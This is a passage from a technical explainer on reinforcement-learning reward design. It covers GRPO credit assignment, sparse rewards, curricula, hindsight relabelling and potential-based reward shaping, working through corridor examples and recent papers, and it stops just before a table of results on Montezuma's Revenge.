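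When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, 99.8 per cent of its groups of six attempts contained some shared steps. But a group counts even if only two attempts open with the same token and a third does not. The proportion of shared text is more informative, and it rose sharply as the model's accuracy on validation problems levelled off. This proportion rises when attempts become more alike, so the richer credit comes with less exploration.

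Sullivan and Koller also consider it a flaw that the update multiplies a step's contribution by the number of attempts that share it. The best attempt in the example begins with JKL, yet the update makes JKL less likely, and the penalty counts three times because three attempts share those tokens. If a shared opening has an above-average score, the same multiplication strengthens it and discourages the model from trying alternatives. Their remedy, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of attempts that share that step.

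They first tested it on a small tree of left and right moves, where one path earned the highest reward but similar paths earned negative ones. In one setting, models trained with GRPO found the best path early on but never took it in the last 50 steps, while models trained with λ-GRPO took it in 75 per cent of attempts on average. They then trained two language models of about 1 billion parameters, each in two set-ups, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. λ-GRPO outperformed GRPO in 15 of the 20 comparisons and reached its best validation score in less than half as many steps on average. Many of the differences are within the margin of error, and they may not carry over to much larger models.

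Whether this is a flaw is also debatable, because attempts that begin with JKL do score below average under the current policy. The average update follows the expected return because each opening counts as often as the policy produces it. λ-GRPO leaves the reward alone but changes the expected update, so its benefits come from departing from the policy gradient rather than following it more accurately.

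### Groups in which every attempt fails

Hidden step-level credit doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails. A common response is to discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample new ones. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, finding each useful group takes about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 attempts.

Resampling also affects how fair a comparison with outcome-only training is. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compares a detailed rubric reward with a binary one. The experimenters resampled uniform groups for the rubric reward but not for the binary reward, to expose the stall in learning that such groups cause. This isolates the problem well, but it makes the binary runs weaker than outcome-only training with resampling would be.

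A graded score for the final answer can help even without intermediate rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tested three rewards for training a model with fewer than a billion parameters to answer questions by searching. One reward gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. Another, token F1, gave partial credit for overlapping words. The exact-match reward did worst in all three random seeds, even when exact match was the measure of success.

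For example, if the reference answer is "Barack Obama", the answer "President Barack Obama" scores 0 on exact match but 0.8 on token F1. This partial credit lets GRPO rank attempts that would all score 0 on exact match, so the model learns faster. But token F1 also gives 0.8 to "not Barack Obama", so the reward is no longer eval-correct.

### Making success more frequent

Designers can also keep the same reward but change the situations in which the agent practises. A *curriculum* selects or orders tasks by difficulty. When a model solves a problem half the time, 99.2 per cent of its groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with only 7.7 per cent when it solves the problem one time in a hundred. Training on problems of medium difficulty therefore wastes fewer attempts, and harder problems become useful as the model improves.

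Another approach is to start the agent near the goal. In the corridor, an agent moving at random from one step away reaches the goal on its first move half the time. Once it has learned that move, it can start two steps away and needs only one more correct move to reach a position it already knows. Each of the ten stages needs about two attempts for a first success, so the total is about twenty, compared with 1,024 for an agent moving at random to walk straight to the goal from the original start. Florensa and colleagues (2017) automated this idea for simulated robots in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, choosing starting points from which the current policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

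This requires placing the agent in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but often hard with a physical robot. For a language model, the trainer can supply the first part of a known solution and have the model complete it.

A policy that is optimal from every state stays optimal when the starting points change. But a network with limited capacity may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, and then the choice of practice tasks influences what it learns. Finishing training with the original tasks reduces this risk.

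*Hindsight relabelling* uses failed episodes. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) gave the policy its goal as an input. They stored each episode with its original goal, then stored it again as if the agent had been aiming for a state it reached. An agent that ends up four steps to the left of the corridor's start has missed its goal, but the episode still shows how to reach that position. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different goal, which the basic policy gradient cannot do.

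"Hindsight Experience Replay" relabels attempts as if the agent had been aiming for the state it reached. The paper tested this on a puzzle in which the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target string. The algorithm DQN failed on strings longer than 13 bits without relabelling but solved strings of up to 50 bits with it. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push, slide and pick up objects from a reward that only distinguished success from failure. With shaped rewards based on the object's distance from its target, the arm learned none of these tasks, with or without relabelling.

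Relabelling can mislead the agent if its actions have random results. Suppose a button at the start of the corridor takes the agent to the goal one time in ten and otherwise drops it into a pit, which ends the episode. Pressing the button is worth 0.1, far less than the 0.914 for walking. But relabelling records every press as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up, whether that was the goal or the pit. In the relabelled episodes, pressing the button to reach the goal therefore always works and seems to be worth 1. The episodes with their original goals reduce this error but don't remove it, so the agent may come to prefer the button even though the reward is unchanged.

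### The echo trap

Even when a model has successes to learn from, training on tasks with many turns can collapse. In *RAGEN* (2025), language-model agents trained on small tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban improved at first and then got worse. In a task about choosing between uncertain rewards, the agents' reasoning was varied early in training but later became nearly always the same. *RAGEN* calls this pattern the *echo trap* because the model keeps reusing reasoning memorised from its own earlier output.

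Outcome rewards can contribute to this. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) points out that a binary reward cannot distinguish a lucky success from one that came from good reasoning. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including any stock phrases. As the attempts become more alike, their rewards do too, so GRPO has less and less signal to correct the habit.

Sparse reward is probably not the only cause, since training a model on its own output can reduce variety by itself. The algorithm also matters. In *RAGEN*'s experiments, PPO, which learns a value function, collapsed later than GRPO and reached higher performance, but did not prevent the decline. *Deep Research* describes another remedy, which is to exclude from training any attempt with a turn that makes no progress, such as a fragment or a repetition.

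Monitoring has to cover more than the variety of the text, because a model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still produce much the same reasoning for different inputs. *RAGEN-2* (2026) distinguishes how much the reasoning varies for a single input from how much it depends on the input.

A rising success rate can also hide the problem. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a software-engineering agent whose validation score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 per cent during training. Meanwhile, its average number of turns rose from about 36 to 76, and the number of attempts that a filter flagged as degenerate rose from 23 to 194. The filter flagged attempts in which the agent gave up almost at once, failed without editing any code, or failed after more than 60 turns. The outcome reward was zero for all of these failures, however long they took. The developers discarded this version of the agent despite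 its higher score and continued with one that had not collapsed.

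## Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

When every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives training nothing to work with. Bonuses along the way can fill that gap, but the ones described so far can also make circling, stalling or crashing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of added reward that avoids this in any task, provided a few conditions hold. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which usually expresses how close the state is to success. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the original reward R,

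F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it returns. The theorem is that a policy is optimal under R + F exactly when it is optimal under R. This holds for any Φ, so a badly chosen potential can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best.

### Why the added rewards cancel

Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

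[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which leaves

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero where the episode ends, the first term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero. In an endless episode, it approaches zero as N grows because γᴺ does. In both cases, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot influence.

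The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. The same sum applies from any state s onwards, so shaping lowers the return from s by Φ(s), whatever the agent does next.
2. Averaging over chance gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy, where Q′ is the value with shaping.
3. Φ(s) is the same for all actions in s, so the action with the highest Q also has the highest Q′.

V(s) also falls by Φ(s), so advantages do not change. As Klassen notes, the identity holds for every policy, including poor ones. A policy whose return is 0.01 below the best is still 0.01 below it with shaping, and the whole ranking of policies stays the same.

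### The corridor with a potential

In the corridor from the earlier sections, a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the goal made it best to shuttle back and forth without ever arriving. Now let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the goal, so that it is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step earns +0.109 if the agent goes right and −0.089 if it goes left. Over a whole path the returns are:

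| Path | From the goal | From shaping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.914 | 1 | 1.914 |
| One step left, then straight to the goal | 0.895 | 1 | 1.895 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every path gains exactly 1 from shaping, so the direct path keeps its lead.

Even with discounting, stepping left and coming back yields no net gain in shaping reward. The two moves earn −0.089 + 0.99 × 0.110 ≈ +0.020, but they also delay the remaining shaping rewards, which are worth 1 in total. That delay reduces their value by 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.020, which cancels the amount earned.

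### What the necessity result says

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Unless the designer assumes something about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplying by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best.

Every bonus that is not potential-based changes the optimum in some task, but not necessarily in the task at hand. Suppose the corridor's bonus for forward steps is 0.01 instead of 0.1. It is still not potential-based, because stepping back carries no penalty. But walking straight to the goal remains optimal, because the bonus is below the limit worked out earlier, about a fiftieth of the goal reward. If the goal reward falls from 1 to 0.4, the same bonus exceeds the limit. From one step away, shuttling is then worth 0.50 and entering the goal only 0.41.

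A designer who knows the reward and the layout can therefore use a bonus that isn't potential-based, but has to recheck it whenever either changes. Partial knowledge may not be enough, since *Calculus on MDPs* proves that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer knows some kinds of facts about how actions lead from one state to the next.

### A first guess for Q-learning

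The theorem describes the optimum, which an agent reaches late in training, if at all. The effect on the way there depends on the algorithm. The clearest case is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how much of the error in brackets the correction removes.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by the potential Φ(s) for every action in each state s. Wiewiora proved that if both learners have the same experiences, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

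The first step right in the corridor shows why. If the shaped learner's table starts at zero, its error is the shaping reward, 0.109. The other learner starts with −1 for the first state and −0.9 for the next, so its error is 0.99 × (−0.9) − (−1) = 0.109. In general, the different starting values add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error, which is the shaping reward. Both tables therefore receive the same correction and still differ by Φ(s), so the same argument applies to the next move. Because this gap is the same for all actions in a state, any rule that chooses by comparing Q-values, as nearly all the usual rules do, works the same way for both learners.

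For Q-learning, a potential is a first guess at the value of each state, which experience gradually overwrites. A good guess can help a lot. Suppose the agent's table starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. Without shaping, it moves at random until it happens to reach the goal. With shaping, it avoids repeating a wrong step from the same place after taking it once, and it first reaches the goal after 21 moves on average.

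The same potential can also trap the agent. With α = 1, the agent's first step right raises that estimate to 0.109. If it then steps back, the shaping reward is −0.090, but the state it returns to now has a positive estimated value, so the estimate for stepping back becomes −0.090 + 0.99 × 0.109 ≈ +0.018. This is higher than the estimate for going on, which is still zero because the agent hasn't tried it. Shaping hasn't changed the optimal policy, but the agent isn't learning it. It will shuttle between the two positions until an occasional random move breaks the pattern.

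Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a potential guides the first updates well. These updates should raise an action's Q-value above its starting value if the action leads to a higher potential, reduce it if the action leads to a lower one, and not raise it if the agent stands still. Whether this happens depends on Φ, the starting Q-values and the original rewards. The corridor's potential breaks the last rule, since standing still at the start would earn 0.01.

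They tested the starting values on a 25 × 25 grid, using the best possible potential, the optimal value function. When the Q-table started at 1 or at −1, Q-learning had not converged after 100,000 steps. When it started at 0, Q-learning learned fast but took much longer to become stable, and an offset of only 0.01 fixed that. If the starting values are too high, each action the agent tries looks worse than the untried ones, so it has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, even when it is wrong.

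If the potential Φ just before the goal is larger than the goal reward, the agent's first arrival earns a negative total and looks like a mistake. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping Φ below the goal reward. They also show that adding a suitable constant to Φ, except where episodes end, can compensate for awkward starting values. But this changes the reward for the last move by the whole constant, which can make every kind of ending look good or every kind look bad.

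### A baseline for policy gradients

Shaping works differently in a policy gradient that uses full returns, where it turns each return Gₜ into Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so

Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) · Φ(s) = Φ(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = Φ(s) · ∇1 = 0

Any such number is called a *baseline*. The value V(s) is the usual choice, and a potential far from V(s) can add noise instead of removing it.

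Potential-based shaping therefore does not help exploration here. Suppose the agent moves at random in the corridor and does not reach the goal within ten moves. Without shaping, every Gₜ is 0 and there is no update. Shaping reinforces each move, right or left, in proportion to the agent's distance from the goal. These updates cancel out over many episodes, so they only add noise. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of stepping right, shaping makes the variance of a one-episode update about 120 times as large.

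GRPO removes the shaping if it compares total returns. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each return, and this term cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

PPO and many similar algorithms fall between these cases, because they judge an action partly by a learned estimate V̂ of the value of the state it leads to. With shaping, the one-step judgement is

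r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

An unshaped agent would get the same number if its value estimate were V̂ + Φ. The potential is again a first guess at the value, and it helps as long as it improves on what the value network has learned.

### When the potential is the true value

If Φ is the value function V of the current policy, the expected shaped reward for an action is

E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

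When the potential is the optimal value function, each shaped reward equals, on average, the action's long-term advantage, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. In the corridor, the optimal value at distance d is 0.99ᵈ⁻¹, so every step right earns 0 and a step left from the start earns 0.99¹¹ − 0.99⁹ ≈ −0.018. This is the advantage calculated in the first section, but the agent now receives it immediately.

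Designers do not have the optimal values, which would make training unnecessary, so they approximate them. Klassen describes two potentials from the original experiments. The first was for a grid in which a move went the intended way 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the estimated number of moves left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The second was for a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. If n of these five subgoals are complete and the whole task takes about t moves, the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. This assumes that the subgoals take equally long and that the agent is halfway to the next one.

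### Where episodes end

The cancellation leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) behind unless the final potential is zero. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this leftover term can reverse an agent's choice. From a state with potential 0, an agent can enter one of two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.10. Setting the final potential to zero solves the problem, but removing the shaping reward on the final move does not, because the states just before the end can have the same unequal potentials.

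Shaping can change the best policy even when there is only one goal. Subtracting 2 from every potential in the corridor, including the goal's, makes it best never to arrive, because arriving on the tenth move then leaves a term of −2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −1.81 in the return, which outweighs the 0.914 from the goal.

The same condition explains why a constant reward per step changed the optimum in the first section. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1), except at the end of an episode. With γ = 0.99, the potential is −100c, so returning it to zero would require a shaping reward of 100c on the final move. This would compensate the agent for the constant rewards it gives up by finishing. A plain constant reward doesn't include this final reward, so the agent may do better by not finishing.

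Grześ applies the rule to time limits as well. If the corridor agent is nine steps from the goal when it makes its last permitted move, that move must earn 0 − (−0.9) = +0.9. Although the agent has failed, this reward only offsets its earlier losses, so a near miss and a walk in the wrong direction end with the same total shaping reward.

Keeping the potential at the time limit gives partial credit for getting close, which designers may want. But it would also rank a policy that always stops two steps short of the goal above one that reaches the goal one time in twenty and otherwise ends where it began.

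### Discounts that do not match

The γ in the shaping reward must also be the one the agent uses for its return, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state. If a designer leaves it out of the shaping reward, then

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term doesn't change the optimal policy, but the last term is an ordinary bonus for being in states with high potential. With γ = 0.99, this bonus equals 1 per cent of Φ at every step.

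One practical reason to leave out γ is that, with a positive potential, the correct formula penalises any improvement smaller than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ, as Müller and Kudenko show. A robot that acts 100 times a second and raises its potential from 1.0 to 1.3 in half a second gains only 0.006 per step. With γ = 0.99, the threshold starts at about 0.010 and rises with Φ, so the robot receives a negative shaping reward at every step even though it is improving. With a negative potential, the formula can instead reward moving away from the goal, as it does in the corridor when the agent is more than 99 steps away. Neither flaw changes the optimal policy, but both can mislead an agent early in training.

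### Potentials that change, or that depend on actions

Designers often learn the potential while the agent is training, so Φ keeps changing. Some researchers thought that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko prove otherwise. The terms still cancel if the algorithm uses each state's potential as it was when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Shaping adds the potential of s′ at time t′ to the reward when the agent reaches s′, and subtracts it on the next move. If the algorithm recalculated that potential in between, the two terms would not fully cancel. When the potential changes over time, shaping is no longer equivalent to a choice of starting Q-values, because those are set before the changes happen.

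When several agents learn together, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

A potential can also depend on the action, which lets a designer recommend particular moves. *Calculus on MDPs* credits this extension to Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003). The shaping reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action, and the sum still telescopes. But Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them. If the potential is 0.5 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left, the shaped values at the corridor's start are 0.914 − 0.5 = 0.414 for right and 0.895 for left. An agent that compared these directly would go left, although both the potential and the original reward favour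 going right.

### A running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* tested hand-made potentials on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The basic reward was already dense, given mainly for following speed and turning commands, with penalties for jerky or forceful movement. The experimenters introduced three more terms, for an upright body, a set height and regular leg positions. They either added each term directly to the reward at every step or used it as a potential, and trained ten agents with PPO in each condition.

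The potentials made learning only slightly faster and the final return slightly higher. The more noticeable benefit was consistency, with a variance between the ten runs of 0.946 for potentials, 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. Potentials were also far less sensitive to poor tuning. When the experimenters varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, large direct bonuses made the robot pursue the bonus at the expense of running, while potentials had much less effect. The robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct bonuses, close to the bonus's target of 0.60, and at 0.639 metres with potentials.

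This is useful evidence about tuning, but it is little evidence about sparse rewards. It is also not a strict test of the theorem, because the experimenters left γ out of the shaping reward after discounted potentials made training unstable. As a result, the robot also received 1 per cent of each potential as a direct bonus.

### Potentials from pretrained models

More recent work takes the potential from a pretrained model instead of a hand-written formula for progress. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on top of a frozen vision model to score two camera images against a written goal. The training data came from 24 tasks in Meta-World+, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table. The network learned to rank pairs of situations as each task's existing dense reward ranked them.

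They then used the score as a potential, added to a reward for success alone, and trained PPO agents on eight of the tasks for up to a million steps. Agents solved a few tasks, such as closing a window, from the sparse reward alone. They solved most of the others only with the potential or the original dense reward, and never solved the assembly task. The potential could thus replace measurements available only in a simulator. Reward design was still needed, because the network had learned from hand-written dense rewards for the same tasks.

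Krack and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not strictly apply because images show only part of the state, but this seems more cautious than necessary. The sum of the shaping rewards telescopes whatever numbers are used as potentials, as long as the last is zero and the policy cannot influence the first. Missing state information can make the shaping harder to learn from, but it does not change which policy has the highest expected return.

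In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used no existing dense rewards. They showed pairs of images to small vision-language models, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, and asked which image was closer to a written goal. A separate network learned a score from the answers. They mapped this score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and used it as the potential. They compared their method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that adds such a score directly to the reward.

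On five robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, the potential improved on the sparse reward every time. Adding the score directly helped about as much on two tasks but interfered with learning on the other three. The theorem predicts this pattern because errors in a potential, unlike errors in a direct bonus, cannot change the optimum.

The vision-language models' accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 48 to 75 per cent, while always choosing the same image would score 49.5 per cent. Shaping helped slightly even on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. In another test, on opening a door, the experimenters replaced the model with a judge whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times. Higher accuracy led to faster learning. When every label was wrong, agents did worse than the sparse-reward agents at first, but later overtook them.

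Some of the benefit therefore does not depend on the model's judgement. This may be because a positive potential subtracts (1 − γ)Φ from the agent's reward for each step it stays in one place, which encourages it to move around. In Q-learning, this resembles starting with high value estimates, which Wiewiora notes can greatly shorten the search for a goal. A comparison with the sparse reward alone cannot separate this effect from the benefit of the labels.

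In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied potential-based shaping to language-model agents in two text-based environments, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. For each task, they listed milestones based on the task description and one successful expert attempt. A frozen model then judged which milestone the agent had reached, and that milestone determined the potential, a number between 0 and 1. The judge they used for training picked the right milestone 87 per cent of the time in ALFWorld and 70 per cent in ScienceWorld.

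Zhao and colleagues wanted the intermediate potentials to affect the return, but these cancel when the shaping reward and the return use the same discount. They therefore discounted future rewards by γρ, with ρ below 1, and kept γ in the shaping reward. By the same algebra as before, this gives the agent a direct bonus of γ(1 − ρ)Φ at every step. They acknowledge that the change gives up policy invariance.

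Such a bonus lets the agent gain reward by undoing and redoing its progress. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, raising the potential from 0 to 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.792. Losing that progress on the next move gives a penalty of 0.8, which is worth about 0.713 after discounting by γρ = 0.891. The agent returns to where it began with a net gain of about 0.08. If the bonus also used a discount of 0.891, the net gain would be zero.

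In their experiments, the method beat GRPO with outcome rewards in all six combinations of model and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs each. The largest gain was in ScienceWorld, where the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 66.4 to 74.7 per cent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the potential, because the method also gave each step its own advantage and took its milestones from expert attempts that the GRPO agents never had.

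## Converting other bonuses into a form that keeps the optimal policy

A potential assigns a number to each state, but many useful bonuses do not have that form. A designer may know which moves are good without knowing how good each position is, and an exploration bonus such as RND depends on everything the agent has seen during training. Several methods convert an arbitrary bonus into one that does not change the optimal policy. These methods differ in the quality of their guarantees and in how much of the original bonus's guidance they keep.

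### A potential learned from advice

Advice written directly as a potential can cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one of these states to the other, the undiscounted shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the action gets no encouragement.

In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed learning the potential instead. The designer writes the advice as an ordinary bonus R†, and a second value function Φ(s, a) learns from its negative while the agent trains:

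Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is a learning rate and a′ is the next action. The agent's shaping reward is F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Once Φ has converged, the bracketed term is zero on average, so the average shaping reward equals R†.

One experiment tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes, because they learned to collect it repeatedly by moving in cycles. Agents with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than agents given no bonus.

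An agent must normally add an action-dependent potential back before it compares actions, as the previous section explained. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) proved that the agent must add back the current Φ(s, a), and that the starting value is the right correction only for its very first action. Their proof refuted an argument by Harutyunyan and colleagues that only the starting values of Φ matter here, so starting at zero would make the correction unnecessary.

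The flaw is also visible without the proof. If the shaping reward equals R† on average, the agent earns R† on average and can profit from the same cycles as before. The original experiments did not reveal the flaw because they used only helpful advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the learned potential, Φ, on a 2 × 2 grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agents failed to converge on the optimal policy, even with more exploration. Adding the current Φ back fixed this. But when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ fall throughout training, so the agent adds back a lower value than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. The correction then takes away more than the advice gave, and the agent learns to avoid the recommended moves.

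### Fading the advice

Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward untouched. Q learns from the original reward, Φ learns from the negated advice as before, and the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Since −Φ is the long-run value of following the advice, the agent tends to follow the advice at first. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent is an ordinary learner, however bad the advice was.

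PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the hostile expert, and good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and on a pole-balancing task. However, the best speed of fading depended on the advice. After trying several values on the small grid, the experimenters found that C = 5 worked best with the hostile expert and C = 50 with the helpful one. A designer who can't tell whether the advice is good can't use these results to choose C.

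### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Another family of methods pays the bonus and later takes it back. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, start from an identity. If F(t) is the bonus at step t and U(t) is the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t onwards, then

F(t) = U(t) − γU(t + 1)

This is a potential-based reward with Φ = −U. Any bonus already has the right form at every step, and the guarantee fails only at the boundary, where the total depends on what the agent did. Their method, PBIM, therefore pays the bonus as usual until the last move of an N-move episode. On that move it takes everything back with interest:

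F′(N − 1) = −[F(0)/γᴺ⁻¹ + F(1)/γᴺ⁻² + … + F(N − 2)/γ]

The interest offsets the discount on the late deduction, so the discounted bonuses and deduction add up to exactly zero. In the corridor example, where each forward step earns a bonus of 0.1, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 0.9 on its first nine moves and loses 0.947 on the tenth. An agent that shuttles back and forth for a hundred moves collects 5 and loses 8.62. Neither agent's discounted return changes, so the direct path is still better.

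The proof requires that a bonus depend only on what the agent has done so far. Future bonuses and their matching subtractions then cancel, leaving only the subtractions for bonuses from earlier steps, which the current action cannot change. RND and most other exploration bonuses meet this condition. One exception is *empowerment*, which is larger in states where the agent's later actions have more influence on what happens.

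Forbes and colleagues see the long delay as an advantage because the agent can follow the bonus for a while before it learns that the bonus adds nothing overall. But a steady positive bonus followed by a large negative correction that cancels it can also teach the agent that the later parts of an episode are bad, when they are often the most useful for exploration. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the running average from each bonus, so that both the bonuses and the correction average about zero.

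*Generalized reward matching* (GRM) lets the designer choose when each repayment falls due. In the simplest family, the agent repays each bonus after D moves, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. Away from the two ends of the episode, the reward is

F′(t) = F(t) − F(t − D)/γᴰ

The bonus vanishes when D = 0, and the method becomes PBIM when D is as long as the episode. Forbes and colleagues prove that the general form of GRM covers the same rewards as potential-based shaping that preserves optimality.

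They tested both methods on the 8×8 DoorKey puzzle with a bonus that shrank each time the agent revisited a position in an episode. Such a bonus can make it worthwhile to stall, for example by turning left and right on the spot. In the setting with the strongest incentive to stall, these were the results over 10 million training steps:

| Bonus | Steps until the agent learned the task | Moves per episode afterwards |
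|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | Never learned | – |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

In an easier setting, where the plain bonus did less harm, some of the conversions led to faster learning than the plain bonus and others to slower learning.

### Editing only the harmful part of a bonus

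PBIM and GRM make the total bonus independent of the agent's choices, which is stricter than necessary to preserve the optimal policy. A bonus can favour some actions over others as long as it never makes a worse action look best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ADOPS, a method that allows such bonuses.

ADOPS needs separate value estimates for the original reward (marked E, for extrinsic) and for the bonus (marked I, for intrinsic). It compares the total value of the state with the total value of the action the agent took:

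Ω = [V_E + V_I] − [Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)]

It then adds a correction F₂ to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number:

- if Q_E < V_E, then F₂ = min(0, Ω − ε)
- if Q_E ≥ V_E, then F₂ = max(0, Ω)

ADOPS changes a bonus only when needed to preserve how an action compares with the policy's average under the original reward. If the action is below average, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action below average with the bonus included. If the action is at or above average, ADOPS raises the bonus enough to keep it there.

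Suppose V_E is 0.90 and V_I is 0.30, so the state's total value is 1.20. An action with Q_E = 0.88 is slightly worse than average. If it earns a bonus of 0.10 and leads to further bonuses worth 0.30, its total is 1.28, and the bonus would make it appear better than average. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.02, which keeps the total below 1.20. If the bonus were only 0.01, the total would be 1.19, and ADOPS would not change it.

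ADOPS fits its correction to the original reward's values, so it is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result that only potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy in every task.

The proof makes strong assumptions. In its ideal form, ADOPS uses the values of an optimal policy, which are unknown before training. The practical form uses the values of the current policy instead, and the main proof assumes they are exact. The proof also assumes that training settles only on "stable" policies. Roughly, a policy is unstable if switching its action in one state gives a policy that scores better under any mixture of the two. This assumption is reasonable because any algorithm that explores enough around its current policy should find such an improvement.

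The assumption of exact values is harder to justify. Forbes and colleagues extend the argument to estimates by assuming that these converge with bounded error, but the estimates come from neural networks that are least accurate early in training. When rewards are sparse, a policy can also fail to reach any reward. Q_E and V_E are then both zero everywhere, so ADOPS treats every action as good and raises the bonus of any action that the exploration bonus ranks below average, which weakens the incentive to explore.

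A variant called ADOPES avoids much of this by multiplying F₂ by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the agent starts with the plain bonus and ends with the fully corrected one.

### The comparison on Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game in which RND agents repeatedly interacted with skulls. Its rewards are so sparse that agents depend on an exploration bonus to find them. All agents trained with PPO and RND. The table compares each method's final scores with those from 20 runs using the plain RND bonus. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

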